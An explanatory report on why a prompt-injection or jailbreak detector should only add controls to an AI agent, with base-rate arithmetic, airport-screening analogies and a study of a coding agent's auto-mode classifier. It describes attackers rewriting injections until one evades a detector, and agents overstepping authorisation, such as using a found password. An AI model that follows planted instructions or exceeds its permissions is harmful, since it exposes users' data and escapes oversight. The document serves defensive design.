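# Why a detector for adversarial inputs should tighten controls and never relax them

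## What a detector does and what it means to tighten or relax a control

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, such as opening web pages, running commands and sending messages. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and some of them plant instructions in it to redirect the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the more effective attacks now look more like social engineering than crude commands to ignore earlier orders. Many systems therefore run a detector, which is a classifier, a rule set or a second language model that estimates whether an input is an attack. Detectors also check for jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's rules.

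Suppose a user asks an agent to read a supplier's web page and email a summary to a colleague. The agent fetches the page, and a detector gives the text a score of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (attack). The detector flags inputs that score 0.5 or higher as apparent attacks, so it doesn't flag this page. Under the system's ordinary settings, the user must approve every outgoing message, because a hijacked agent could misuse email. OpenAI, writing about browser agents, gives forwarding a sensitive email as an example of what such an agent could do. The designer has to decide whether a low score justifies skipping the approval, and what should happen when the score is 0.93.

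Under the tighten-only rule, a detector's output may tighten the baseline controls but never relax them. Baseline controls are the restrictions that apply to an action when the system consults no detector. Tightening means adding a restriction, such as an approval request, a narrower permission or a block. Relaxing means removing one because the detector found nothing wrong. If an action already requires the user's approval, a score of 0.93 may lead the system to block it, while a score of 0.12 leaves the approval requirement in place.

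Most deployed agents have some baseline controls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production systems as of April 2026. They found limits on scope (which folders, services or networks the agent may touch) in 16, approval requests during the run in 15 and written policies in 14.

The rule can also be written as max(*b*, *d*), where *b* is the baseline response, *d* is the response indicated by the detector, and max selects the stricter of the two. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents, includes a similar defence. Before each tool call, a series of rules can return allow, review or block, and the gate applies the strictest result. The rule that reads the detector's results can only add a review or a block, so a low score cannot cancel a review that another rule requires, for example because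 the tool runs shell commands.

The first of two competing views is that a detector may relax a control that it outperforms. How well an approval request protects depends on the person reading it, and people tire of clicking "approve". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that hands those approvals to a classifier, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 2026. Claude Code also has a separate probe that can only tighten controls. It scans web pages and files before the agent reads them and adds a warning when the text looks like an injection, but it doesn't relax any control when a scan is clean.

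The second rival view holds that safety should rest on fixed limits that don't depend on a detector. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a "fence", a policy that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. Under a fence, the agent in the example loses its email tool when it opens the supplier's page, whatever the page contains and however the detector scores it. The agent then can't finish the user's task, even if the page is harmless. The tighten-only rule allows a fence, which is a very strict baseline. The disagreement is over how much a detector adds to one.

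### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A detector can make two kinds of error, each with its own rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of attacks that it does not flag. The two rates have different denominators, which is important later in this report.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which an input is flagged. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 harmless pages and 10 attacks, and with the threshold at 0.5 it flags 30 harmless pages and misses one attack, for a false positive rate of 3% and a miss rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might cut the flagged harmless pages to 5 but increase the missed attacks to three, for rates of 0.5% and 30%. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other without changing the detector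 itself, and only a better detector can lower both rates.

Some designs split the tradeoff between false positives and missed attacks across stages. In Anthropic's auto mode, a fast first filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines only what the first flagged. The second stage removes most of the false positives but lets a few additional dangerous actions through. For operators with a single detector, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends calibrating the scores before picking a threshold and reporting what share of attacks the detector catches at a fixed, low false positive rate. An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance at the false positive rates an operator can tolerate.

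### What can follow a flag

A flag has no effect until the system attaches a response to it. The usual responses, from mildest to strictest, look like this in the email case:

1. Log: the system records the flag, and the email proceeds under the baseline controls.
2. Warn the model: the system adds a note that the page may contain planted instructions.
3. Narrow permissions: the agent may now write only to addresses inside the user's organisation, say, or only save a draft.
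4. Ask a person: work stops until someone approves or refuses, which makes this a live interruption.
5. Block: the email does not go out, though the agent may carry on with the rest of the task.
6. End the session: the agent stops altogether.

The first two add no restriction, so strictly speaking they do not tighten anything. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a warning in the prompt takes away none of an agent's capabilities. A model that has already been fooled by the planted instructions may ignore the warning too. Jarmak similarly counts a human reviewer's rejection as a gate only if it can stop execution, since otherwise the agent can still take the action.

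The numbered order is also only approximate. If the baseline already includes an approval request, the fourth step adds nothing unless a second or better-informed person has to answer. Taking the email tool away for the rest of the session can disrupt the user's work more than a single question would. Systems often combine several steps. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, a person has to step in, and if no one is available, the process ends.

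Letting a second check overrule a flag is a borderline case. *CARE* (2026), a method for vetting the shell commands that agents propose, first sorts commands into allow, warn and deny. A language model then reviews the ambiguous warnings and may clear them, but it cannot overturn denials. If a cleared command still meets the same controls it would have met without a detector, the second check has only withdrawn a restriction that the first one added. If clearance also lets the command skip an approval that the baseline requires, the system has relaxed a control and broken the tighten-only rule.

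### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. That sounds like a good detector. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks and 999,900 are harmless. The detector flags 90 of the attacks and 9,999 of the harmless inputs, 10,089 flags altogether. Fewer than 1% of them point to an attack, or in other words, about 111 of every 112 flags are false. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

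P(attack | flag) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0089

The result surprises people because they tend to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is. Statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied it to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Intrusion detection systems search a computer's activity records for signs of a break-in, and Axelsson imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site's security officer would face about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. For two-thirds of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, even if the detector never missed an intrusion. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions,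 limit how useful such a system can be.

The same holds in the example above. Raising the share of attacks caught from 90% to 100% leaves about 1% of flags genuine, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that to about 8%. The base rate matters just as much, and 1 in 10,000 is only an assumption. If 1 input in 100 were an attack, as perhaps in a public mailbox, nearly half of the same detector's flags would be right. An operator who does not know roughly how often attacks arrive cannot tell how likely a flag is to be right.

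The 2000 journal version of Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* added evidence from control rooms in power stations and paper mills, where studies suggested that most operators lose all faith in an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. Operators still face the dilemma described in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

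The tighten-only rule depends on the arithmetic for unflagged inputs, which gets less attention. In the example, the detector misses 10 attacks among 989,911 unflagged inputs, or about 1 in 99,000, so an unflagged input is harmless with a probability of 99.999%. That figure does not justify dropping the approval request, because 99.99% of inputs were harmless before the detector ran. Axelsson's formula shows that the probability stays close to 1 however poor the detector is, because attacks are rare. Even if a detector never flagged anything, 99.99% of its unflagged inputs would be harmless. If a system relaxes controls for unflagged inputs, the 10 missed attacks also escape the approval request. Missed attacks do not always score just below the threshold, either. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that three detectors scored one type of genuine injection close to zero.

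### Fail-safe defaults, and what the rule adds to them

The idea behind the tighten-only rule is older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for secure design in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them is fail-safe defaults, the principle that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. The system denies access by default, and the protection scheme identifies the conditions under which access is allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965.

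Their argument is based on how each kind of design fails. When a mechanism that grants permission has a mistake in it, it tends to refuse someone who should have had access, and the operator soon learns of the fault because that person complains. A mistake in a mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let in someone who should have been kept out, and in normal use nobody may notice.

A detector looks for reasons to refuse. When it misses an attack, it raises no flag, so the result looks the same as if there had been no attack. The tighten-only rule doesn't prevent these misses, but it limits their consequences. Permission must come from the baseline controls, through a user's approval or a written policy, and the detector can only add reasons to refuse. The absence of a flag means only that one particular test found nothing, so it doesn't count as permission.

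This goes further than the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about which users and programs may access which files, not about statistical estimates. A defender of relaxing controls could accept fail-safe defaults in full and reply that a classifier's "allow" is an explicit permission, provided the system refuses whenever the classifier is unsure. The judge in *CARE* does default to denial under uncertainty. The principle therefore rules out relaxing controls only if an estimate of harmlessness cannot count as a permission. Saltzer and Schroeder also did not treat their principles as absolute. They regarded a violation as a warning sign and a reason to review that part of the design carefully.

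A detector can also give no answer, because it crashes or takes too long. When a check breaks or gives no answer, a system that lets actions through fails open, and one that stops them fails closed. If the detector times out on the supplier's page and the system fails open, the email still needs the user's approval under the tighten-only rule. In a system that accepted a clean score in place of that approval, the same timeout would send the email with no check.

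Failing closed avoids this but reduces availability, which is the ability of legitimate users to get the service when they need it. Saltzer and Schroeder listed "denial of use" as one of three kinds of security violation, along with unauthorised release and modification of information. Their examples included crashing the system and firing a bullet into the computer. An attacker who can provoke false flags can deny use less conspicuously, and the tighten-only rule does not prevent this.

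## The case for a detector that can only tighten controls

The tighten-only rule does not protect availability, so the case for it rests on how it changes an attack's chance of success, *h*. In the email example, *h* is the probability that instructions planted in the supplier's page get a message sent to the attacker. Its value depends on which controls the email has to pass: *h₀* under the baseline controls, *h₁* under the tightened controls that follow a flag, and *h₋* under the relaxed controls that some systems apply to unflagged inputs. If stricter controls are safer, *h₁* is the smallest of these values and *h₋* the largest. The detector's miss rate is *m*.

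### The guarantee and the break-even point

Without a detector, every attack faces the baseline and succeeds with probability *h₀*. Under the tighten-only rule, the attacks that the detector misses still face the baseline, and the others face the tightened controls. An attack's overall chance of success is

*m*·*h₀* + (1 − *m*)·*h₁*

This is a weighted average of *h₀* and *h₁*, so it never exceeds *h₀*. If the detector misses every attack (*m* = 1), the result is *h₀*. An operator can therefore add a detector of unknown quality without making attacks more likely to succeed.

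If the detector also relaxes controls, the attacks it misses face the relaxed controls instead:

*m*·*h₋* + (1 − *m*)·*h₁*

This can exceed *h₀*. The system becomes worse than one with no detector once

*m* > (*h₀* − *h₁*) / (*h₋* − *h₁*)

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack succeeds 80% of the time under relaxed controls, 30% under the baseline and 5% under tightened controls. The limit is then (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or one third.

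| Miss rate | No detector | Detector only tightens | Detector also relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 30% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 33.3% | 30% | 13.3% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Catching an attack lowers its chance of success by 25 percentage points, while missing one raises it by 50. The detector therefore has to catch at least two attacks for every one it misses to avoid raising the average chance of success.

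A detector that relaxes controls can still be much better than none. At a miss rate of 10%, it cuts an attack's chance of success from 30% to 12.5%. A tighten-only detector with the same miss rate cuts it to 7.5%, and the gap between the two designs is always *m*·(*h₋* − *h₀*). But the relaxing design interrupts people less.

The break-even point also depends on how strong the baseline is. If users approve almost every email without reading it, *h₀* might be 70%, and the limit rises to 87% because relaxing a baseline that weak gives up little protection. With a strict baseline that lets through only 10% of attacks, the limit falls to about 7%.

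Both formulas treat all attacks as alike, but an injection subtle enough to get past a detector may also be more likely to fool the person who has to approve the email. The tighten-only guarantee still holds, because no individual attack meets weaker controls than it would have met without the detector. The break-even point, however, falls if the attacks that the detector misses are also the ones that gain most from relaxed controls.

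### Attackers influence the miss rate

An operator estimates *m* by running a set of test attacks through the detector, but real attackers can use other inputs. They can also rewrite an injection that failed and try again. If a detector has a 90% chance of catching each rewritten version, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 22 versions gets through is about 90% (1 − 0.9²²). In practice the versions resemble one another, so an attacker may need more attempts, though learning what the detector reacts to could reduce the number. Because attackers partly control *m*, a designer has to consider what happens as it approaches 1.

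In the illustrative example, an attacker who can always evade the detector succeeds 30% of the time under the tighten-only rule and 80% of the time if the system relaxes controls for unflagged inputs. Under either design, a flagged attack succeeds 5% of the time. Evading a tighten-only detector only returns the attacker to the 30% baseline. Evading a detector that relaxes controls gives the attacker more freedom than a system with no detector would, so attackers have reason to put much more effort into evading it.

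### Probing an airport screening system

Airport security had a version of this problem long before AI agents. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, analysed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US aviation regulator had deployed in 1999. Every passenger went through a metal detector. CAPS also scored passengers by comparing data about their ticket purchases with a secret profile. It flagged the highest scorers on each flight, between 3% and 8% of passengers, for closer inspection, along with a few others chosen at random.

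The government kept the profile secret, but passengers could tell when staff had singled them out. Charles Simonyi, a senior Microsoft engineer, realized he had been flagged after security staff unpacked his bags on trip after trip. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that a terrorist group could exploit this without learning what was in the profile. The group sends a member on an ordinary flight, carrying nothing illegal, to see whether CAPS flags them. If it does, the group tries someone else. Once a member has flown several times without being flagged, the group gives them a weapon. The name "Carnival Booth" refers to a fairground stall where anyone can step up and see if they are a winner.

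To measure the effect, Chakrabarti and Strauss compared two airports with enough staff to search 8% of passengers closely. One airport picks all 8% at random. The other picks 6% by profile and 2% at random. They assumed that a close search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and standard screening 25% of the time, and they acknowledged that these values were arbitrary. The random airport then catches

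0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%

of attackers, whatever the attackers do. If *C* is the chance that the profile flags the attacker, the profiling airport catches

0.75 × (0.02 + *C*) + 0.25 × (0.98 − *C*) = 26% + 0.5*C*

Profiling is better than random selection only if *C* is above 6%. After an unlimited number of unflagged test flights, *C* falls to zero, and the profiling airport catches 26%, three percentage points less than the random one.

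No group can make unlimited test flights, so Chakrabarti and Strauss ran a simulation to find out how many it would need. They did not know the real distribution of CAPS scores, so they tried several. In one, terrorists averaged 50 out of 100 and other passengers 30. In another, representing a very accurate profile, the averages were 70 and 20. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each distribution and each number of test flights. The accuracy of the profile made little difference to the results. Profiling became worse than random selection once the group required four unflagged flights before an attack, and the profile was useless after six.

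CAPS only tightens controls if the baseline is metal detectors alone, since a flag adds a search and nobody skips the metal detector. Under these assumptions, metal detectors alone catch 25% of attackers, and CAPS catches 26% even when attackers evade the profile completely. Profiling still does worse than random selection because the number of staff is fixed. Searching flagged passengers leaves fewer staff for random searches, so an unflagged passenger's chance of a close search drops from 8% to 2%. If random searches are the baseline, this is a relaxation, and the group can use test flights to find people who aren't flagged and so benefit from it.

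The break-even miss rate is about 94%. No one would deploy a detector that missed 94% of attacks in testing, but the simulation suggests that an attacker who can probe the system may reach that rate even against a profile that works well on attackers who don't probe.

The main reply came from Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* They pointed out that the Carnival Booth argument assumes the group has unlimited members, that the members' risk ratings are independent, and that the group will attack whatever the odds. If attackers can be deterred, probing may work against them. In one of their examples, a lone terrorist will attack only with at least a 25% chance of success. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging this person, basic screening catches the weapon 20% of the time, and a close search catches it 85% of the time. Without a test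 flight, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 41%, so the terrorist attacks. With a test flight, the terrorist has a 60% chance of discovering the flag and giving up, so the overall chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 0.80, or 32%.

This kind of deterrence is probably weaker for prompt injection. The lone terrorist can't change their risk rating, whereas someone who writes injections can edit the text and try again, usually without risking arrest. The point about independence applies better, because a detector that catches one version of an attack is likely to catch similar ones.

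Both papers support stronger baseline screening. When Chakrabarti and Strauss raised the detection rate of standard screening from 25% to 40%, the airport that picked passengers for extra screening at random caught 42.8% of attackers instead of 29%. They also described the arrest of Ahmed Ressam, who drove off a ferry into the United States in December 1999 with explosives hidden in his car. His false identity had passed a background check, but a customs officer noticed his nervous answers to routine questions and had the car searched.

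Martonosi and Barnett made the same point with a formula. If basic screening catches a share *p₁* of attackers, a close search catches *p₂*, and the profile picks out a share *C* of attackers for close search, the system stops roughly *p₁* + *C*·(*p₂* − *p₁*) of them. With their guesses of 20% for *p₁*, 50% for *p₂* and 50% for *C*, the total is 35%. Improving both basic screening and the close search by five points raises it to 40%, while making the profile five points better at picking out attackers raises it only to 36.5%. They declined to turn this into a policy recommendation because nobody knew the real values.

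### The rule in software

Some software for AI agents already applies the tighten-only rule. Harn, a system for running agents, records where the text an agent reads came from. It treats text from the open internet and from external tool servers as untrusted, unless the operator has listed the server as trusted. Once an agent has read untrusted text, Harn requires approval before the agent uses a tool that could send information over the network, or one that deletes or moves content. The requirement depends on the text's origin, so a harmless-looking page also triggers it.

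A detector can then score the same text. If it flags the text, Harn extends the approval requirement to tools that write or edit files in the agent's workspace. A low score does not remove any approval requirement. In the email example, the agent would need approval to send the summary whether the page scored 0.12 or 0.93. At 0.93, it would also need approval to save the summary to a file.

Harn's built-in detector looks for suspicious phrases and hidden characters, and operators can replace it with a neural network that catches more attacks. If the network fails to load, Harn goes back to the built-in detector. Harn then probably misses more attacks, but it still requires approval for network tools. But that requirement applies only where the operator has installed an approval policy, so in an unattended run without one, there is no approval requirement for a flag to extend.

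The library ai-tool-guard checks an agent's tool calls. According to ai-tool-guard's *Injection Detection*, a detector scores the arguments of each call, and the operator chooses what happens when the score reaches a threshold. By default, the library only records the score, but it can also block the call or require a person's approval for a call that would otherwise have gone ahead. No option removes a restriction when the score is low.

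The library handles conflicts between policy rules in a similar way. As ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine* explains, the strictest matching rule applies, even if a more permissive rule has higher priority. A denial overrides an approval request, and an approval request overrides permission. If no rule matches, though, the call goes ahead. For an operator who has written no rules, the baseline is therefore empty, and the tighten-only guarantee means only that attacks succeed no more often than they would with no restrictions.

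Claude Code also gives denials precedence. Anthropic documents that Claude Code first checks rules that deny a tool, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow the tool. Users can add their own checks, called hooks, which run before each tool call. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a hook can block a call even when the user has turned off permission prompts, but a hook that returns "allow" cannot override a rule that denies the call. Zeph's *policy gate.rs*, part of another agent system, denies calls it would otherwise allow when a session's risk level reaches its maximum.

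A small programming mistake can break the rule and let a flag relax a control. Suppose a policy denies all deletions, and a flag sets the verdict to "ask for approval". If the program lets the latest verdict replace the earlier one, a flagged deletion goes to a person who may approve it, while an unflagged deletion stays blocked.

### Adding a second trigger

The guarantee also holds when any one of several triggers can tighten the controls. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested such a combination in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. They started with a guardrail that judges each prompt separately, then added a monitor that checks recent prompts for signs of a previously unseen attack method.

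The monitor examines the target model's internal representation of each prompt. For every known attack method, it calculates roughly what share of that method's sample prompts are at least as unusual as the new one. A very small share is evidence that the new prompt did not come from that method. The monitor averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-matching method fits poorly three times in a row. Before the alarm, the system intervenes only on prompts that the guardrail flags, but from then on it escalates every prompt, for example to a stricter review.

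The researchers replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, an older open model, including 1,729 successful jailbreaks. On average, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 30.4% of these jailbreaks on its own and 37.4% with the monitor. Adding the monitor to a different guardrail raised its rate from 39.7% to 47.1%. With a second version of the monitor, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream of prompts, the two guardrails caught 40.0% and 49.7%.

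Qian and colleagues note that the change could not have been negative, because when any trigger is enough to escalate a prompt, an extra trigger can add interceptions but never remove any. An improvement therefore doesn't prove that the monitor is good at recognising new attacks, since a trigger that escalated prompts at random would also intercept some. The monitors intercepted between five and eight successful attacks for every 100 additional prompts they escalated. A simpler trigger based on the guardrail's own scores intercepted none, but the researchers had calibrated it to different alarm limits, so the comparison is not fair.

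The study also treats every prompt as harmless once it is escalated, which amounts to setting *h₁* to zero. No human reviewers took part, and the attacks were recorded, so the attackers could not react to being stopped. All the prompts came from attacks, so the results do not show how often the monitor would inconvenience ordinary users.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The detector helps only if stricter controls are safer in practice. According to Martonosi and Barnett, several of the September 11 hijackers received extra scrutiny at the airport, but staff let all of them board. The extra screening neither looked for box cutters nor forbade them. When *h₁* is no lower than *h₀*, even a perfect detector achieves nothing. If the stricter response is itself dangerous, as when a block stops an agent halfway through an urgent repair, *h₁* may be higher than *h₀*, in which case the guarantee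 fails.

Some controls also can't be clearly ranked by strictness. Requiring approval for every email and allowing emails only to colleagues are one example, since neither limit includes the other. If a flag replaces the approval requirement with the restriction on recipients, harmful emails to colleagues no longer need approval. The safe solution is to apply both, so that the agent can do only what the baseline and the response to the flag each permit.

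Adding a detector must not weaken the baseline. A user who knows that a detector is running may read approval requests less carefully, and an operator may delete a rule that now looks redundant. If this raises *h₀* from 30% to 50% while *h₁* stays at 5%, the system is worse than the original one without a detector when the miss rate exceeds 56%. If the baseline slips all the way to the relaxed level of 80%, the limit is again one third, and the system behaves exactly like one that relaxes controls for unflagged inputs, although nobody programmed it to. Operators can watch for this by testing how well the baseline stops attacks when the detector is off.

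Escalations must not use up resources the baseline needs. At the profiling airport, closer inspection of flagged passengers took staff away from random searches. In an AI system, the scarce resource is often a reviewer's attention. If flagged cases leave reviewers less time for ordinary approval requests, missed attacks face a weaker check and *h₀* rises. Attackers can make this worse by causing false alarms.

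The detector must also not give attackers a new way in. It reads text that attackers have written, and if it is a language model, planted instructions may redirect it just as they redirect the agent. The guarantee still holds if the detector can only return a score, because a wrong score is at worst a missed attack. The danger is greater if the detector has its own tools, or if it passes the agent a written explanation, which may repeat the attacker's instructions. A detector can also expose data. The documentation for ai-tool-guard gives an example where a custom detector passes a call's arguments to a language model. If another company runs that model, any confidential text in the arguments goes to that company.

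Even when all these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the success of attacks, and neither formula has a term for harmless inputs. A detector that flags everything satisfies the guarantee and lowers the chance of a successful attack to *h₁*, but it also adds restrictions to every legitimate task. The guarantee also leaves out the burden of keeping the baseline in place for unflagged inputs. Take the earlier example of a million inputs that include 100 attacks, with a detector that misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs, and suppose that each input leads to one email that needs approval. With the illustrative success rates, about 30 attacks succeed without a detector, 7.5 with a tighten-only detector and 12.5 with one that also relaxes controls. Relaxing controls therefore lets five more attacks succeed and spares users 989,901 approval requests for harmless emails.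 If attackers learn to evade the detector completely, 80 attacks succeed with the detector that relaxes controls, compared with 30 with the tighten-only detector.

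## The case for letting a detector relax controls

A user who had to approve 989,901 harmless emails would soon stop reading the requests, so the requests would no longer stop attacks. Supporters of relaxing controls therefore question whether the approval requests that the tighten-only rule preserves provide much protection. If a tired user catches few dangerous actions and a classifier catches most of them, letting the classifier decide can make the system safer and remove the interruptions.

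The best-documented example is auto mode, which Anthropic released for Claude Code in March 2026. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

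### How auto mode works

In auto mode, an action goes through these steps instead of the approval prompts of manual mode:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. Tools that only read or search can run, and so can most actions that the user has allowed in advance. Rules that forbid an action or require a prompt still apply.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without reaching the classifier, apart from a few protected files. Anthropic's reason is that users can review these edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files.
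3. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the two-stage classifier. The first stage answers only yes or no to the question of whether to block, and after a no the action goes ahead without an approval request. After a yes, the second stage examines the same information again and reasons through it before deciding.
4. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent tries another route, until three blocks in a row or twenty in total return the decisions to the user.

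According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, when a run with no user present reaches that limit, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working instead of ending the run.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the contents of web pages and files so that planted instructions don't reach the classifier. Without this information, if the agent tries to cancel a job on a shared computer, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the proposed actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

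In the email example, the classifier would see that the user asked for a summary to go to a colleague and that the agent is about to send a message, but it would not see the supplier's page. If the message is addressed to a stranger, the classifier should block it, whatever led the agent to choose that address. If it is addressed to the colleague, it goes out without approval. An injection that only changed the wording of the summary would be harder to catch this way.

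Claude Code's injection probe, which can only add warnings, follows the opposite rule, so one product contains both designs.

### Anthropic's first measurements

Anthropic initially tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by using a password it found. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data to outsiders.

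| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With both stages, the classifier would wrongly block about 40 of 10,000 harmless calls, and the agent would usually have to retry once for each.

The 17% miss rate is much less certain. It represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may also miss more of those.

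In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of the user's consent as sufficient. For instance, a user might have approved a similar action earlier without meaning to approve every later one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

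Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with manual approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even when a tester approved it.

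The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how many commands only one of the two blocked, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

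The totals show that the classifier would be a far better check than these testers if a system could have only one, but the tighten-only rule allows both. Requiring commands to pass both would have blocked 943 of them, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, provided that people behave the same way when a classifier is also running.

To get those six extra blocks, testers have to answer every prompt in every session. If each tester answered 50 prompts, the total would be 52,650, or nearly 8,800 for each additional dangerous command blocked. Ordinary work would take more prompts per blocked command, because most sessions don't contain a dangerous command.

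The testers also caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked 5.2% of those, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught. If the two kinds of error had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Commands that the classifier missed apparently tended to look acceptable to people too.

Testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same. Manual approval therefore protects least during long autonomous tasks, which generate the most prompts.

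These results weaken an assumption behind the tighten-only rule, that controls which are stricter on paper are also much safer. Requiring approval is stricter on paper than letting an action run, but in this study approval requests stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. By the break-even formula given earlier, replacing approval requests with the classifier would reduce safety only if the classifier missed more than 86% of dangerous commands, and it missed 11%. If reviewers caught 95% of dangerous commands, that limit would fall to 5%, and the same classifier would make the system less safe.

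The study has several limitations. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work, though being watched may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the results are little evidence of how the testers or the classifier would handle doubtful ones. Nobody tried to get around the classifier. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since longer uninterrupted sessions make its product more useful.

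Anthropic looked for the same pattern in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the study with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have done so according to the task. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more often, the auto mode percentage falls without any change in the amount of harm.

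### Which baseline auto mode relaxes

Auto mode relaxes controls for users who previously approved each action, because it lets an action run without their approval whenever the classifier finds nothing wrong. For users who previously let Claude Code run without any checks, the classifier only adds restrictions, so auto mode satisfies the tighten-only rule.

Anthropic first aimed auto mode at people who skip permissions. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a middle path with less risk than skipping all permissions. Anthropic judged the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for these users, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action by hand. Once auto mode became the default, it also applied to new users who would otherwise have started in manual mode, so the relevant comparison became manual approval as people actually practise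 it.

That comparison favours auto mode even more if it includes the people who turn prompts off. Suppose a quarter of sessions have no checks, and users in the rest block 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did. Manual approval as a default would then stop only about 10% of dangerous commands overall. A designer who judges manual approval by how people actually use it will conclude that relaxing it gives up little protection.

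Defenders of the tighten-only rule can object that this makes the rule too easy to satisfy. An operator could remove every approval request, call the result the baseline, and present any detector as an improvement. To prevent this, the operator would have to fix the baseline before choosing a detector, and set it to the controls they would be willing to ship without a detector. By that standard, auto mode is a relaxation, because Claude Code shipped with manual approval as its default.

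The objection may show only that the operator should replace manual approval as the baseline. The tighten-only rule doesn't help the operator decide whether to keep a baseline. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, 800 would run only under manual approval and six only under auto mode. A designer who insists that no individual attack may face a weaker check has to reject auto mode because of those six, unless users also keep all their approval prompts.

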